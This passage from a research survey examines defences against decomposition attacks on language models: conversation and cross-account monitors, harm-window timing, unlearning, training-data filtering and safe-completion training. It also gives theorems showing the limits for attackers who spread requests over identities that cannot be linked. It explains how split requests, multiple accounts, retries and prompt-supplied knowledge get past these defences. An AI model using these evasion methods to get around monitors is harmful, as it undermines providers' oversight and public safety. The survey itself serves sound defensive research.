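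A later version uses 3.5 per cent as much computing as the original system. It starts with a probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's activations, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. It then combines the two scores. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the errors of a probe and a classifier overlapped less than those of two classifiers, which makes the pair better suited to a two-stage check.

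The 0.05 per cent rate is per request. If flags fell at random, someone who sent 400 requests would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one refusal. People who ask about sensitive science would probably be flagged more often than others. In the researchers' comparison, the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

These tests concerned jailbreaks, where the reply itself contains forbidden detail and the request may help a filter detect it. A list of building permits contains nothing forbidden, and reading the contractor's question with it would not help a filter. The low flag rate is good evidence that it is practical for a large service to check every exchange, but it isn't evidence about users who combine permitted answers.

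### Stopping the reply that completes the set

A monitor that reads a whole conversation must also decide when to intervene. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define the ideal moment as the closure turn:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

Here $x_t$ contains the conversation so far, the user's latest question and the model's proposed reply. $\text{Suff}(x_t, g)$ is 1 if $x_t$ is enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal $g$, and 0 otherwise. If $x_t$ is never enough, $t^*$ is infinite and the monitor should never block.

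In the four-city example, the closure turn is the third list, which would leave only Porto. Even if a monitor blocks exactly that turn, the user can still narrow the choice to Porto and Graz, an IIL of 0.35 nats. The definition allows this leakage so that people can get ordinary answers until then.

Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to see the proposed reply because the questions alone don't determine what the user learns. For example, the bakery's assistant might answer the same question about oven temperature with "moderately hot" or "160 degrees", and only the exact figure would complete the secret recipe.

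It also matters whether the check comes before or after the user gets the reply. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that checks some replies only after sending them, for instance when it detects a moderate risk or late in a conversation, and uses the result to help decide what to do at the next turn. The reasoning is that a single partly helpful reply is rarely a complete violation but can be a sign that the conversation is moving towards harm. Checking afterwards is reasonable for a gradual jailbreak, where the worst reply is still to come. It is too late for the third list, because the user would already know about Porto by the time a fourth question was refused.

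Shen and colleagues trained a monitor called TurnGate to check each reply before the user receives it. To get training data, they had an automated attacker question commercial models about chemistry and computer security, adapting to the replies until it had enough information to achieve its goal. This produced 8,000 harmful conversations with a known closure turn. They also generated 8,000 conversations with similar vocabulary but safe aims. TurnGate is a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained first on these labelled examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for blocking at the right time.

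The results below are percentages, measured on conversations not used in training. The GPT-5.2 monitor reads only the user's questions. The third row shows results for the small model before reinforcement learning.

| Monitor | Innocent conversations blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked too early | Attacks blocked at the closure turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
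| GPT-5.2, questions only | 35.2 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, labelled examples only | 16.0 | 37.9 | 27.8 | 34.3 |
| TurnGate | 16.6 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

After reinforcement learning, TurnGate missed fewer than half as many attacks and blocked hardly any more innocent conversations. Most of the improvement came from blocking earlier. Of the attacks it stopped, it stopped about half earlier than it needed to. TurnGate clearly beat the GPT-5.2 monitor, but it had also been trained specifically on this kind of attack, so the comparison doesn't show how much reading the replies helped.

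TurnGate did worse on unfamiliar subjects. It scored 1 for each attack it blocked at the closure turn, less for an early block and 0 for a miss. It averaged 0.60 in the main test, but 0.40 on computer security when it had trained only on chemistry.

A service could not accept blocking 16.6 per cent of all innocent conversations. The rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, because most conversations have nothing to do with chemistry or hacking. It could be higher for chemists and security engineers, who may seek the same information as an attacker. The innocent conversations in the test shared the attacker's vocabulary but did not necessarily seek that information.

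### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues study timing for AI agents. Their benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts includes 582 harmful tasks split across requests, 583 innocent tasks for comparison, and versions of the harmful tasks with innocent requests mixed in or with the agent refusing partway. Another 2,828 transcripts concern prompt injection.

For each harmful transcript, the researchers define a harm window. It opens when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful and closes when it takes the action that carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

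Suppose the company treats disclosure of the secret city as the harm. Its agent fetches job adverts at message 5 and building permits at message 9. At message 14 it says it will compare them with the staff fares to identify the city, and at message 20 it tells the user the city is Porto. The harm window runs from message 14 to message 20, so a flag at message 5 would be early and a flag at message 23 would be late.

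The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows results on split tasks for four of them, all using Gemma 4 26B. Recall and the share of first flags inside the window are percentages, with each monitor flagging at most 10 per cent of innocent transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and scores | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.90 | 78 | 33 |
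| Whole conversation, scored on the purpose of the requests together | 0.96 | 96 | 17 |
| Whole conversation, scored on the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94 | 43 |
| Quotations extracted from the conversation | 0.95 | 93 | 50 |

The second monitor was the best of the four at flagging harmful transcripts at any point, but the worst at flagging them inside the window. The timing results are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for the test. Choosing the thresholds beforehand lowered the window scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

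Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. In a sample of 21, most were for preparatory steps, and one came before anything harmful had appeared. Some were only slightly early, because the second monitor often flagged the user's request immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment. When Pramod and colleagues started the window four messages earlier, the scores of the five monitors they checked rose by 14 to 27 points.

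An early flag still stops the attack, and the false-positive rate already counts flagged innocent users. A provider that cares only about blocking harm might therefore prefer the monitor with 96 per cent recall and 17 per cent correct timing. The timing matters more if somebody has to justify the intervention. A reviewer who gets a flag raised at the job adverts has no evidence that the user differs from a job-seeker. The subject of the conversation may also have triggered the flag, in which case innocent users with the same interests would risk being flagged too.

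On most models, monitors that scored the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of cases where the agent refused at the point where it would first have done harm. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. But a provider trying to identify malicious users might want to know about such attempts, since a user who is refused can rephrase the request or try another service. How to count these flags depends on whether the monitor is meant to block harmful actions or to find people who intend them.

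Reading one message at a time worked far better here than in the BSD tests, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.60 for the untrained Llama Guard. An agent on a split task often does something recognisably harmful well before the end, whereas the BSD parts are factual questions. It also matters whether a filter reads the agent's actions. The filters that passed nearly all of DecompBench's instructions read only the user's requests. Checking actions may therefore be a useful stateless defence for agents, although it offers little against a person who only collects facts.

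Gemma 4 wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools, so real conversations may be harder to classify. Language models also labelled where each harm window opens in the split tasks, and two of them agreed on the exact message in only 67.5 per cent of a sample of 40. The permitted false-positive rate of 10 per cent is also high. At that rate, a service with a million innocent users would wrongly flag 100,000 of them.

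### A buffer of suspicious requests

An attacker can start a new conversation for each question, so Brown and colleagues also tested monitors that follow a user across conversations. The simplest design processes the user's most recent requests, up to about a hundred, and discards everything older, including any early warning signs.

Their alternative is a buffer that keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old they are. A filter scores each request as it arrives. A language model then reads the buffer, ordered from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user is malicious. If so, the service refuses the user's later requests. This adds little storage and one model call.

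How much the buffer helped depended on the model. For Llama Guard, which was specially trained for the task, AUC rose only from 0.76 on single requests to 0.79 with the buffer. Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, did worse on single requests but improved much more with the buffer, from 0.71 to 0.86. Brown and colleagues attribute its advantage at finding patterns across requests to its greater ability to learn from the text in its prompt.

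This improves on a stateless filter, but it is hardly accurate enough to act on automatically. By the bell-curve estimate, a detector with an AUC of 0.86 would catch about 21 of the 100 malicious users and cut off about 10,000 innocent ones. The buffer is also still weaker when innocent traffic is mixed in with an attacker's requests.

The buffer has some of the same weakness as the filter that fills it. If a user has a long history, the three requests about the secret city will be in the buffer only if the filter rates them as more suspicious than most of the user's other requests. Heavy users may also look more suspicious than they are. If a filter gives high scores to 5 per cent of innocent requests, someone who has sent 10 will usually have one or no high-scoring requests in the buffer, while someone who has sent 400 will have about 20. The model reads those 20 with about 10 of the user's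 ordinary requests, but without the other 370, which would show how small a share the 20 are. Telling the model how many requests the user has made might help.

The user histories in these tests were random samples of 10 to 400 prompts, but real histories are less random. For example, a student revising for an exam may ask a hundred closely related questions in a week, and a model checking for patterns would detect one in those questions.

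### Grouping similar requests across accounts

A monitor that follows one account misses what the same person does through other accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that links requests by content instead of by account, quickly enough to act before the user gets an answer.

A standard monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score. Another model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program compares this embedding with the average embedding of each group of earlier requests. It adds the request to the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough. The program keeps the most suspicious requests in each group, whichever accounts they came from. If the new request is suspicious, or enough evidence has accumulated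 in its group, a language model reads the group's saved requests together and decides whether to allow the new one. Because the program compares each request with groups rather than with every earlier request, about 99 per cent of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The test attacks were computer security exercises from hacking contests. A freely available model, gpt-oss-120b, divided each exercise among several GPT-5.2 agents, none of which had the full task. On a set of difficult exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 37 to 40 per cent with the agents' help. The researchers hid the attacks in ordinary coding and web traffic, and used GPT-4.1-mini for both monitors.

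| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Standard monitor: recall (false-positive rate) | Clustering monitor: recall (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% (2.7%) | 81.1–87.2% (2.4–3.1%) |
| 100 | 55% (1.5%) | 65.8% (1.5%) |

In these figures, the clustering monitor's advantage stays roughly the same as innocent traffic grows, at 6 to 12 percentage points with less traffic and 11 with more, although Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that it narrows. Recall falls for both monitors. With more traffic, the clustering monitor could reach 85 per cent recall at a false-positive rate of 4.3 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent for the standard monitor.

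An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may already have useful results by then. On a measure of the slowest detections, the clustering monitor cut the number of harmful steps before a refusal from 37.2 to 25.4. Part of this drop comes from missing fewer attacks, since a missed attack counts at its full length. Stopping an attack partway can still prevent a break-in, but it helps less against somebody collecting facts, who keeps every answer received before the refusal.

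Six people with full access to the monitor's workings then spent two months trying to defeat it. It flagged their requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Earlier text from the same conversation also helped, but only up to a few thousand words. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing one tend to try many variations. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who disguise their tasks carefully can still avoid detection.

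One harmful conversation in a hundred is far more than the one malicious user in 10,000 in the earlier example. At a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent, a service with a million innocent conversations would interrupt 15,000 of them. The innocent conversations in the test were also mostly unlike the attacks. The researchers treated every hacking exercise as forbidden, though they made clear that real services need not. Students and professionals often practise on the same exercises in large numbers, so their requests would form the kind of group the monitor looks for, but the measured false-positive rates don't include them.

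## Experiments: removing knowledge or limiting detail in the model

Some defences change the model instead of monitoring its users, so they apply to every request. A developer can remove dangerous knowledge after training, keep it out of the training data, or train the model to give less detail. Against an inferential adversary, each defence helps only if it reduces what a user can work out from the replies, not just what they contain.

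### Unlearning

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, while unlearning is further training meant to remove the knowledge itself. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with the WMDP questions.

RMU uses a forget set of texts on the hazardous subject and a retain set of ordinary texts. It trains a few of the model's layers so that hazardous texts produce disrupted activations and ordinary texts produce nearly the same activations as before. According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), RMU can lower scores on WMDP's biology questions without greatly lowering scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

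Glukhov and colleagues applied RMU to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the guarded models in their decomposition experiment, using forget sets on biology and computer security. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 81.9 | 44.2 |
| WMDP computer security | 56.2 | 29.9 |
| WMDP chemistry | 63.7 | 53.7 |
| MMLU | 82.4 | 76.0 |

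Despite these losses, the decomposition attack remained about as effective as before. One possible reason is that the unlearning was incomplete. Glukhov and colleagues lacked the resources to search for the best settings, so they reused most of the settings from a smaller model. Also, more than a third of the test questions were on chemistry, which the forget set did not cover.

It is hard to tell how much biology knowledge remained in the model. Its score of 44.2 per cent is well above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of these questions right.

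If little hazardous knowledge remained, the sub-questions may have been about general science that the forget set did not cover, or the attack may never have depended much on the guarded model's knowledge. A model that had lost much of its knowledge seemed as useful to the attacker as one that had not, so the lack of a baseline in which the helper answers its own sub-questions matters more here.

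Glukhov and colleagues also tested the attack on a model trained with DeRTa, a method that teaches models to break off and refuse at any point in a reply. The attack remained effective. DeRTa helps when a reply turns harmful partway through, but an inferential adversary can ask questions whose answers are harmless from beginning to end.

### Rebuilding what the model has lost

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect unlearning would not be enough. They give the example of a model that knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose the developer forbids reasoning about tigers and removes the concept completely. A user can still describe a big striped cat, give it any name, and ask the model about it. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove the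 concept of stripes or of size, and the model could then no longer reason properly about zebras.

This works because language models can use information in a prompt even if they never learned it in training. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a provider would still have to filter prompts for attempts to reintroduce the missing knowledge. Their paper is an argument without experiments, so it doesn't establish how often a real model could use knowledge reintroduced this way or how much an attacker would gain. The user in the example also has to know what a tiger is, find the definition elsewhere, or infer it from other information in the model.

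Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, measured how much a developer would have to remove to prevent such inferences. They trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. One of the facts is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If a model loses this fact but still knows that Xavier Ross is both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, a user can deduce it. Wu and colleagues therefore consider a fact $k$ deeply unlearned only if

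$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

$K$ contains the facts the model knew at first, $U$ the facts it has lost, and $R$ 48 rules about families. $\Omega$ is everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules.

Removing only the target fact was fairly easy. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on that fact, did little other damage. Deep unlearning was much harder, because hiding one fact could require removing more than ten others. None of the four methods that Wu and colleagues tried could remove 80 per cent of the necessary facts while keeping 80 per cent of the rest. In the best result, the model lost 23 per cent of the other facts, or about 160, to hide a single family relationship. The 80 per cent threshold for removal is also lenient, since removing four-fifths of a minimal set and nothing else would leave the target fact deducible.

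A developer can limit the damage by choosing carefully which facts to remove. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, used facts from the Harry Potter novels, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. A reader could infer this from either of their parents or any of their five brothers. Each of these seven relatives provides a separate chain of two facts, one about Ron and one about Ginny, so a developer must break at least seven chains to hide the relationship. The researchers' method searches the model's knowledge for such chains, then finds the set of facts whose removal breaks them all and for which the model's total confidence is lowest.

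The table gives results, in per cent, for one common unlearning method and 100 target facts per model. "Chains weakened" measures how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact of each chain fell. A chain counts as fully broken if the model got any fact in it wrong. "Nearby facts kept" is the share of related questions that the model answered as it had before.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: chains weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby facts kept | Gemma4-31B: chains weakened | Gemma4-31B: nearby facts kept |
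|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 79.4 | 88.9 | 56.8 | 89.7 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 96.5 | 64.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Targets and the lowest-cost set | 92.6 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 90.0 |

Removing every supporting fact also cut Gemma's score on a reasoning test from 81.4 per cent to zero, so the training evidently broke the model. The selective method avoided this but left many of Gemma's chains usable. It also became less effective as the number of secrets grew. Across five unlearning methods on Qwen, the average score for weakened chains fell from 99 per cent with 50 secrets to 73 per cent with 200. A hazardous branch of science would involve far more than 200 facts. Wang and colleagues measured the model's confidence in each fact but did not test whether an attacker could put the facts together.

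Unlearning is also fragile when users can download the model. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that attacks that alter the model itself, such as further training, often restore the removed knowledge to nearly its original level.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning hazardous biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. The stricter of their two filters discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The milder one used a classifier in the final stage of training to restore flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

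To prevent the models from using clues such as the length of an answer, the researchers also had them rate each WMDP answer separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers tried teaching models false biology as an additional safeguard, but this did not clearly improve on filtering.

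They found no noticeable loss of general ability. Their test of ordinary biology used high-school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics, because these overlap too much with WMDP. This is a sensible way to check for accidental damage to other subjects, but it doesn't measure what a medical student with ordinary questions about viruses would lose.

The researchers then put the missing facts in the prompt. They used 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, chosen to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, further training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, made them much worse at using the abstract. But no model resisted an attacker who could both retrain it and supply the abstract.

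These results support the claim that users can put knowledge back through the prompt. They provide less evidence about rebuilding it from separate pieces, since each answer was in one passage and the model only had to read it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for such a passage could read it themselves. An inferential adversary might instead supply several harmless passages that contain the answer only in combination, which the experiment did not test.

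Data filtering reduces what users can infer if the discarded documents contained something they need and cannot find elsewhere. It is less useful if the biology left in the training data is enough to reconstruct the answer. The models in these experiments were small, and the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered version scored 50 per cent on WMDP biology. A more capable model might fill gaps in the same material better.

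### Safe-completions

OpenAI's safe-completion training leaves the knowledge in the model but limits how much detail the model gives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier refusal training relied heavily on whether a request sounded malicious. OpenAI's o3 refused one request but fully answered a more innocent-sounding one for the same information. The new training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is based on the model's reply instead. The model learns to answer fully, give only general guidance, or refuse and suggest an alternative.

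During reinforcement learning, each reply gets a reward of

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. For example, if a home baker asks about the oven temperature in the bakery's secret recipe, the exact figure might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. Advice to use a moderate oven and check the cake with a skewer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. If the only possibilities are 160 and 180 degrees, and "moderate" fits both equally well, this advice reveals nothing about the recipe. In such cases, limiting detail does reduce what a user can infer.

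Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and o3 on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT traffic. On dual-use requests, GPT-5 gave safe replies 9 percentage points more often than o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, one to give safe completions and the other to refuse. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and slightly more helpful when its replies were safe. In comparisons on illicit topics, human reviewers rated its reply more helpful 53 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for the version trained to refuse.

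The results for biology were more mixed. On 620 requests related to biological risk, the two versions of the smaller model were about equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored roughly half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. GPT-5's unsafe replies were less serious than o3's, with 14.7 per cent posing a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3.

All of these tests graded each reply separately, as the reward does during training. If the company's assistant had this training, the lists of job adverts, permits and fares could each get full marks for safety, even though together they reveal Porto. Safe-completions could even increase leakage where the model would otherwise refuse, because the user now gets some information. Answers that become more helpful with no change in safety, as in the biology test, are good for students but might also help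 someone who collects partial answers.

No published test appears to measure how safe-completion training affects combined answers. The closest evidence is from experiments by Brown and colleagues, in which a small helper did better on difficult biology questions using GPT-5 than when it split the questions and answered the parts itself. So the training did not eliminate the gain from splitting, but without a version of GPT-5 trained only to refuse for comparison, nobody can tell whether it made the gain smaller or larger.

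*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* uses a design that could test whether safe-completion training makes recombined answers less useful for harmful goals. For each of 600 harmful goals, it asks two models the same five sub-questions and recombines each model's answers in the same way. Four judge models then choose the more useful result without knowing which model it came from. Using this design to compare two versions of one model, with and without safe-completion training, would isolate the training's effect.

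A newer method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This may avoid partial answers to requests the model recognises as harmful, but it has no obvious effect on sub-questions the model would answer anyway.

A fact can influence a model's other replies even if the model consistently refuses to disclose it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, a specially trained adversary extracted complete Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The numbers were in the agents' context, so the result does not directly apply to knowledge learned in training.

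### Knowledge that ordinary users need

Forbidden conclusions often follow from general knowledge, so they are difficult to remove by any of these methods. A model that can explain how viruses spread, teach laboratory technique and reason about both has much of what it needs to answer questions that combine them. The theorem on usefulness implies a similar limit, since ordinary users can learn little if the forbidden knowledge determines the answers they want. Glukhov and colleagues think unlearning could eventually help limit leakage, but only with methods that guarantee an upper bound on how much a user can still infer.

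The best facts to remove would be ones that attackers need and other people rarely ask about. Wang and colleagues take a step in this direction by searching for the set of facts whose removal causes the least loss, but they measure loss by the model's confidence in a fact, not by how many people use it. Their method might therefore remove a fact that the model is unsure of but doctors ask about every day.

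O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reduce how much filtering hurts legitimate users. A provider could train its model on filtered data and give it access to a separate database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. A virologist could then get detailed answers that an anonymous user could not. The provider would have to verify who its users are, and students or amateurs without credentials would still not get those answers.

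## Proofs and simulated traffic: requests spread over many identities

A monitor can read a user's whole history only if the service knows which requests come from that user, and an attacker can hide this by using several accounts. When Brown, Bhargav and colleagues spread hacking exercises over many accounts, a standard monitor caught the attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack by AI agents. Their clustering monitor did better, but its results don't show how well any monitor could do without knowing which requests come from the same user.

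Two 2026 papers with the same first author, Bowen Sun, seem to conflict. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses no account data and catches most split-up attacks. Four months later, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proved that under certain conditions no monitor can stop such attacks without refusing many ordinary users. TwinGate blocked nothing in the later paper's tests.

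### Grouping requests by apparent intent

TwinGate receives only the text of each request. Everyone's requests arrive in one mixed stream, without names, sessions or network addresses. The parts of a split task may differ in subject and wording, like a question about building permits and one about staff air fares, so a standard embedding would put them far apart.

The monitor therefore has two encoders, which are programs that turn a text into an embedding. One is an existing model that the researchers left unchanged, and its embeddings reflect literal meaning. They trained the other on malicious goals that language models had split into parts. This training moves the embeddings of a goal's parts closer to each other and to the embedding of the full goal. In the example of the four cities, the questions about permits and fares would both move closer to "find out where the office will be".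 The training also moves malicious requests away from harmless ones, but it does not move harmless requests closer to each other. A version that did performed far worse.

When a request arrives, TwinGate first compares its literal meaning with that of every stored request. If one is nearly identical, the new request gets the same verdict. Otherwise, TwinGate compares intents and blocks the new request if its intent is close enough to that of any earlier one. The first part of an attack usually passes because nothing earlier matches it. In one test, TwinGate first blocked an attack at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

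Sun, Li and colleagues trained and tested the system on 3.62 million requests. The collection includes about 604,000 unrelated harmless requests, 250,000 harmless tasks split into parts, and 8,681 malicious goals from four public safety benchmarks, also split into parts. The same three models split the harmless and the malicious tasks, so that the monitor could not rely on differences in writing style. The test used a tenth of the data, with goals that did not appear in training.

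On this test, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76 per cent of malicious goals (a recall above 0.76), with a false-positive rate below 0.2 per cent. The false-positive rate is per request, so if errors occurred at random at the full 0.2 per cent, someone who sent 400 harmless requests would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one refusal. By comparison, a monitor that read a sliding window of recent requests flagged more than 10 per cent of harmless ones.

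The researchers also ran a live attack with an automated attacker, which succeeded about 99 per cent of the time against an unprotected model and 9 per cent with TwinGate in place. Attackers who adapted to the monitor, including one with full access to its workings, succeeded at most 18 per cent of the time. Allowing more attempts made little difference. Failed attempts stay in the database, so the monitor has more to compare later ones with.

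That database is a practical constraint because one graphics processor could hold only about six million requests, roughly an hour of traffic at the system's top speed of 1,700 requests per second. Merging similar old requests cut the number of entries to a quarter with little loss of accuracy.

Like a stateless filter, TwinGate cannot distinguish a contractor's request for the building permits from an identical request by the user who wants the secret city. It gives the later request the same verdict as the earlier one.

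### Two worlds with the same record

Sun, Zhao and colleagues start from this problem. They give the service more information than TwinGate has, including its linkable groups, which are sets of requests that can be tied together because, for example, they come from one account. But the service has no information about who pools the answers.

Suppose one account asks the assistant to list the job adverts, another the permits and a third the fares. The accounts could belong to a job-seeker, a contractor and a traveller who never meet, or to a single user who compares the lists. The wording, accounts, times and order of the requests are the same in both cases.

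A monitor that works from this record must make the same decisions in both worlds, as long as any random choices it makes also come out the same. If it lets all three lists through, the user learns the secret in one world and nobody does in the other. Sun, Zhao and colleagues call this non-identification, because it is impossible to tell from the record which world the service is in.

Analyzing the same record in more elaborate ways does not help. The service could draft each reply before deciding whether to send it, inspect the model's activations, or keep retraining its monitor on incoming traffic. All of these methods depend only on the requests it has received, so they give the same results in both worlds.

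The argument shows that such pairs of worlds are possible, but not that every real attack looks the same as some innocent traffic. Attackers may leave traces in their wording or timing that a monitor can use. The theorems that follow measure how much is lost when no such traces exist.

### The price of stopping an attack

Sun, Zhao and colleagues assume that each piece of help an attacker needs has matching benign requests, and that the attacker's request is equally likely to be any one of the matching set. Their other assumptions favor the defender. Their ideal monitor has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each request would give its sender, so a real monitor working from the same record can do no better.

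Suppose that in a given week 40 job-seekers ask for the adverts, 25 contractors ask for the permits and 60 travellers ask for the fares. One user asks for all three, from accounts the company cannot link. The company can stop this user by refusing any one of the three to everyone. Refusing the permits would affect 25 contractors, compared with 40 job-seekers for the adverts and 60 travellers for the fares, so certain protection means refusing at least 25 other people. The company could also refuse the permits to everyone in one week out of five, chosen at random. It would then refuse five contractors a week on average and stop the user a fifth of the time.

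The first theorem gives the best result that any monitor can achieve under these assumptions when the attacker gets one attempt at each piece:

$$\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

ASR, the attack success rate, is the probability that the attacker obtains every piece of a task. With several tasks, it is the rate for the task the monitor protects least well. $B$ is the average number of matched benign requests that the provider refuses during one attack campaign. $D$ is the number it would have to refuse for complete protection. Each task contributes to $D$ the number of matched benign requests for whichever of its pieces has the fewest, and $D$ is the total over all tasks. In the example, $D$ is 25, and a budget of five refusals leaves an ASR of 80 per cent.

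The proof relies on counting refused benign requests. If the monitor can't distinguish the attacker's request from $c$ matching benign ones, blocking it with probability $p$ means refusing $cp$ benign requests on average. Blocking the piece with the smallest $c$ therefore refuses the fewest benign requests, and no mixture of refusals across pieces can lower that number. The provider can reach the limit with a single random choice per campaign. With probability $B/D$ it refuses the piece with the smallest $c$ in every task to everyone, and otherwise it refuses nothing.

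The researchers' main dataset has 91 tasks made of 365 pieces, with 11,393 matched benign requests, and its $D$ is 1,998. Refusing 1 per cent of the matched benign requests, or about 114, leaves an ASR of 94 per cent. Reducing the ASR to zero requires refusing all 1,998, or 17.5 per cent. Tasks have four pieces on average, so if the pieces were equally popular, blocking one per task would mean refusing about a quarter of the benign requests. Blocking the least popular piece of each task brings the share below that.

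Some changes favour the defender. A provider that wants to stop as many tasks as possible, rather than protect against all of them equally, can start with those that require the fewest refusals of benign requests. It can then stop a quarter of the tasks by refusing 2.2 per cent of matched benign requests. Each refusal can also block more tasks when tasks share pieces. With 80 per cent of pieces shared between tasks, complete protection would require refusing 13.4 per cent of matched benign requests.

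But information can still leak when the ASR is zero, because the theorem counts an attack as a failure if any piece is missing. A user who is refused the list of permits still learns something from the other two lists. All-or-nothing scoring makes sense for a computer program that won't run without its last component, but it is less suitable for an inferential adversary, who gains something from most of the answers.

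### When ordinary users are recognisable

The assistant can refuse fewer benign requests if the service can recognise its ordinary users. Suppose all 25 benign permit requests come from one building firm's account, while the attacker uses a new account. The assistant could refuse the first permit request from any account it has no record of. This would block the attacker's only request and one of the firm's, which is 0.8 per cent of the 125 matched benign requests in the example.

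The same thing happens in the dataset of 91 tasks. If the benign requests for each piece come from one stable group, the monitor can bring the ASR to zero by refusing only one of them per task, or 91 requests out of 11,393, again about 0.8 per cent. If the same benign requests each come from a new identity, the share it has to refuse returns to 17.5 per cent.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues also generated many arrangements between these extremes by randomly assigning benign requests to groups. With refusals limited to 1 per cent, a rule that blocked newcomers left a median ASR of 80 per cent, and nine-tenths of the arrangements fell between 36 and 91 per cent. A provider would need to measure how its own customers group to know where it falls in that range. A business service with long-standing clients is presumably better placed than a free chatbot.

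### What retries do to the bound

These results allow one attempt at each piece. A second theorem allows up to $R$ attempts, and lets benign users who meet a refusal try again as well:

$$\text{ASR}_R(\beta) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,[R - (R-1)\beta]}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of benign requests, counting repeats, that the provider refuses. $D$'s counterpart as a proportion is $d$, the sum over all tasks of the share of benign users who want the task's least popular piece. With $d = 0.0506$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the formula gives the following results.

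| Attempts allowed per piece | Lowest possible ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% |
| 5 | 96.0% |
| 16 | 98.8% |

To stop someone who may ask 16 times, the service has to refuse all 16 requests. It cannot tell that person from a contractor who also keeps asking, so each contractor it turns away uses up 16 refusals instead of one. A fixed allowance of refusals therefore stops far fewer people. Recognisable groups no longer protect the service either. The arrangement that brought the ASR to zero with one attempt gives 37 per cent with two and 92 per cent with 16.

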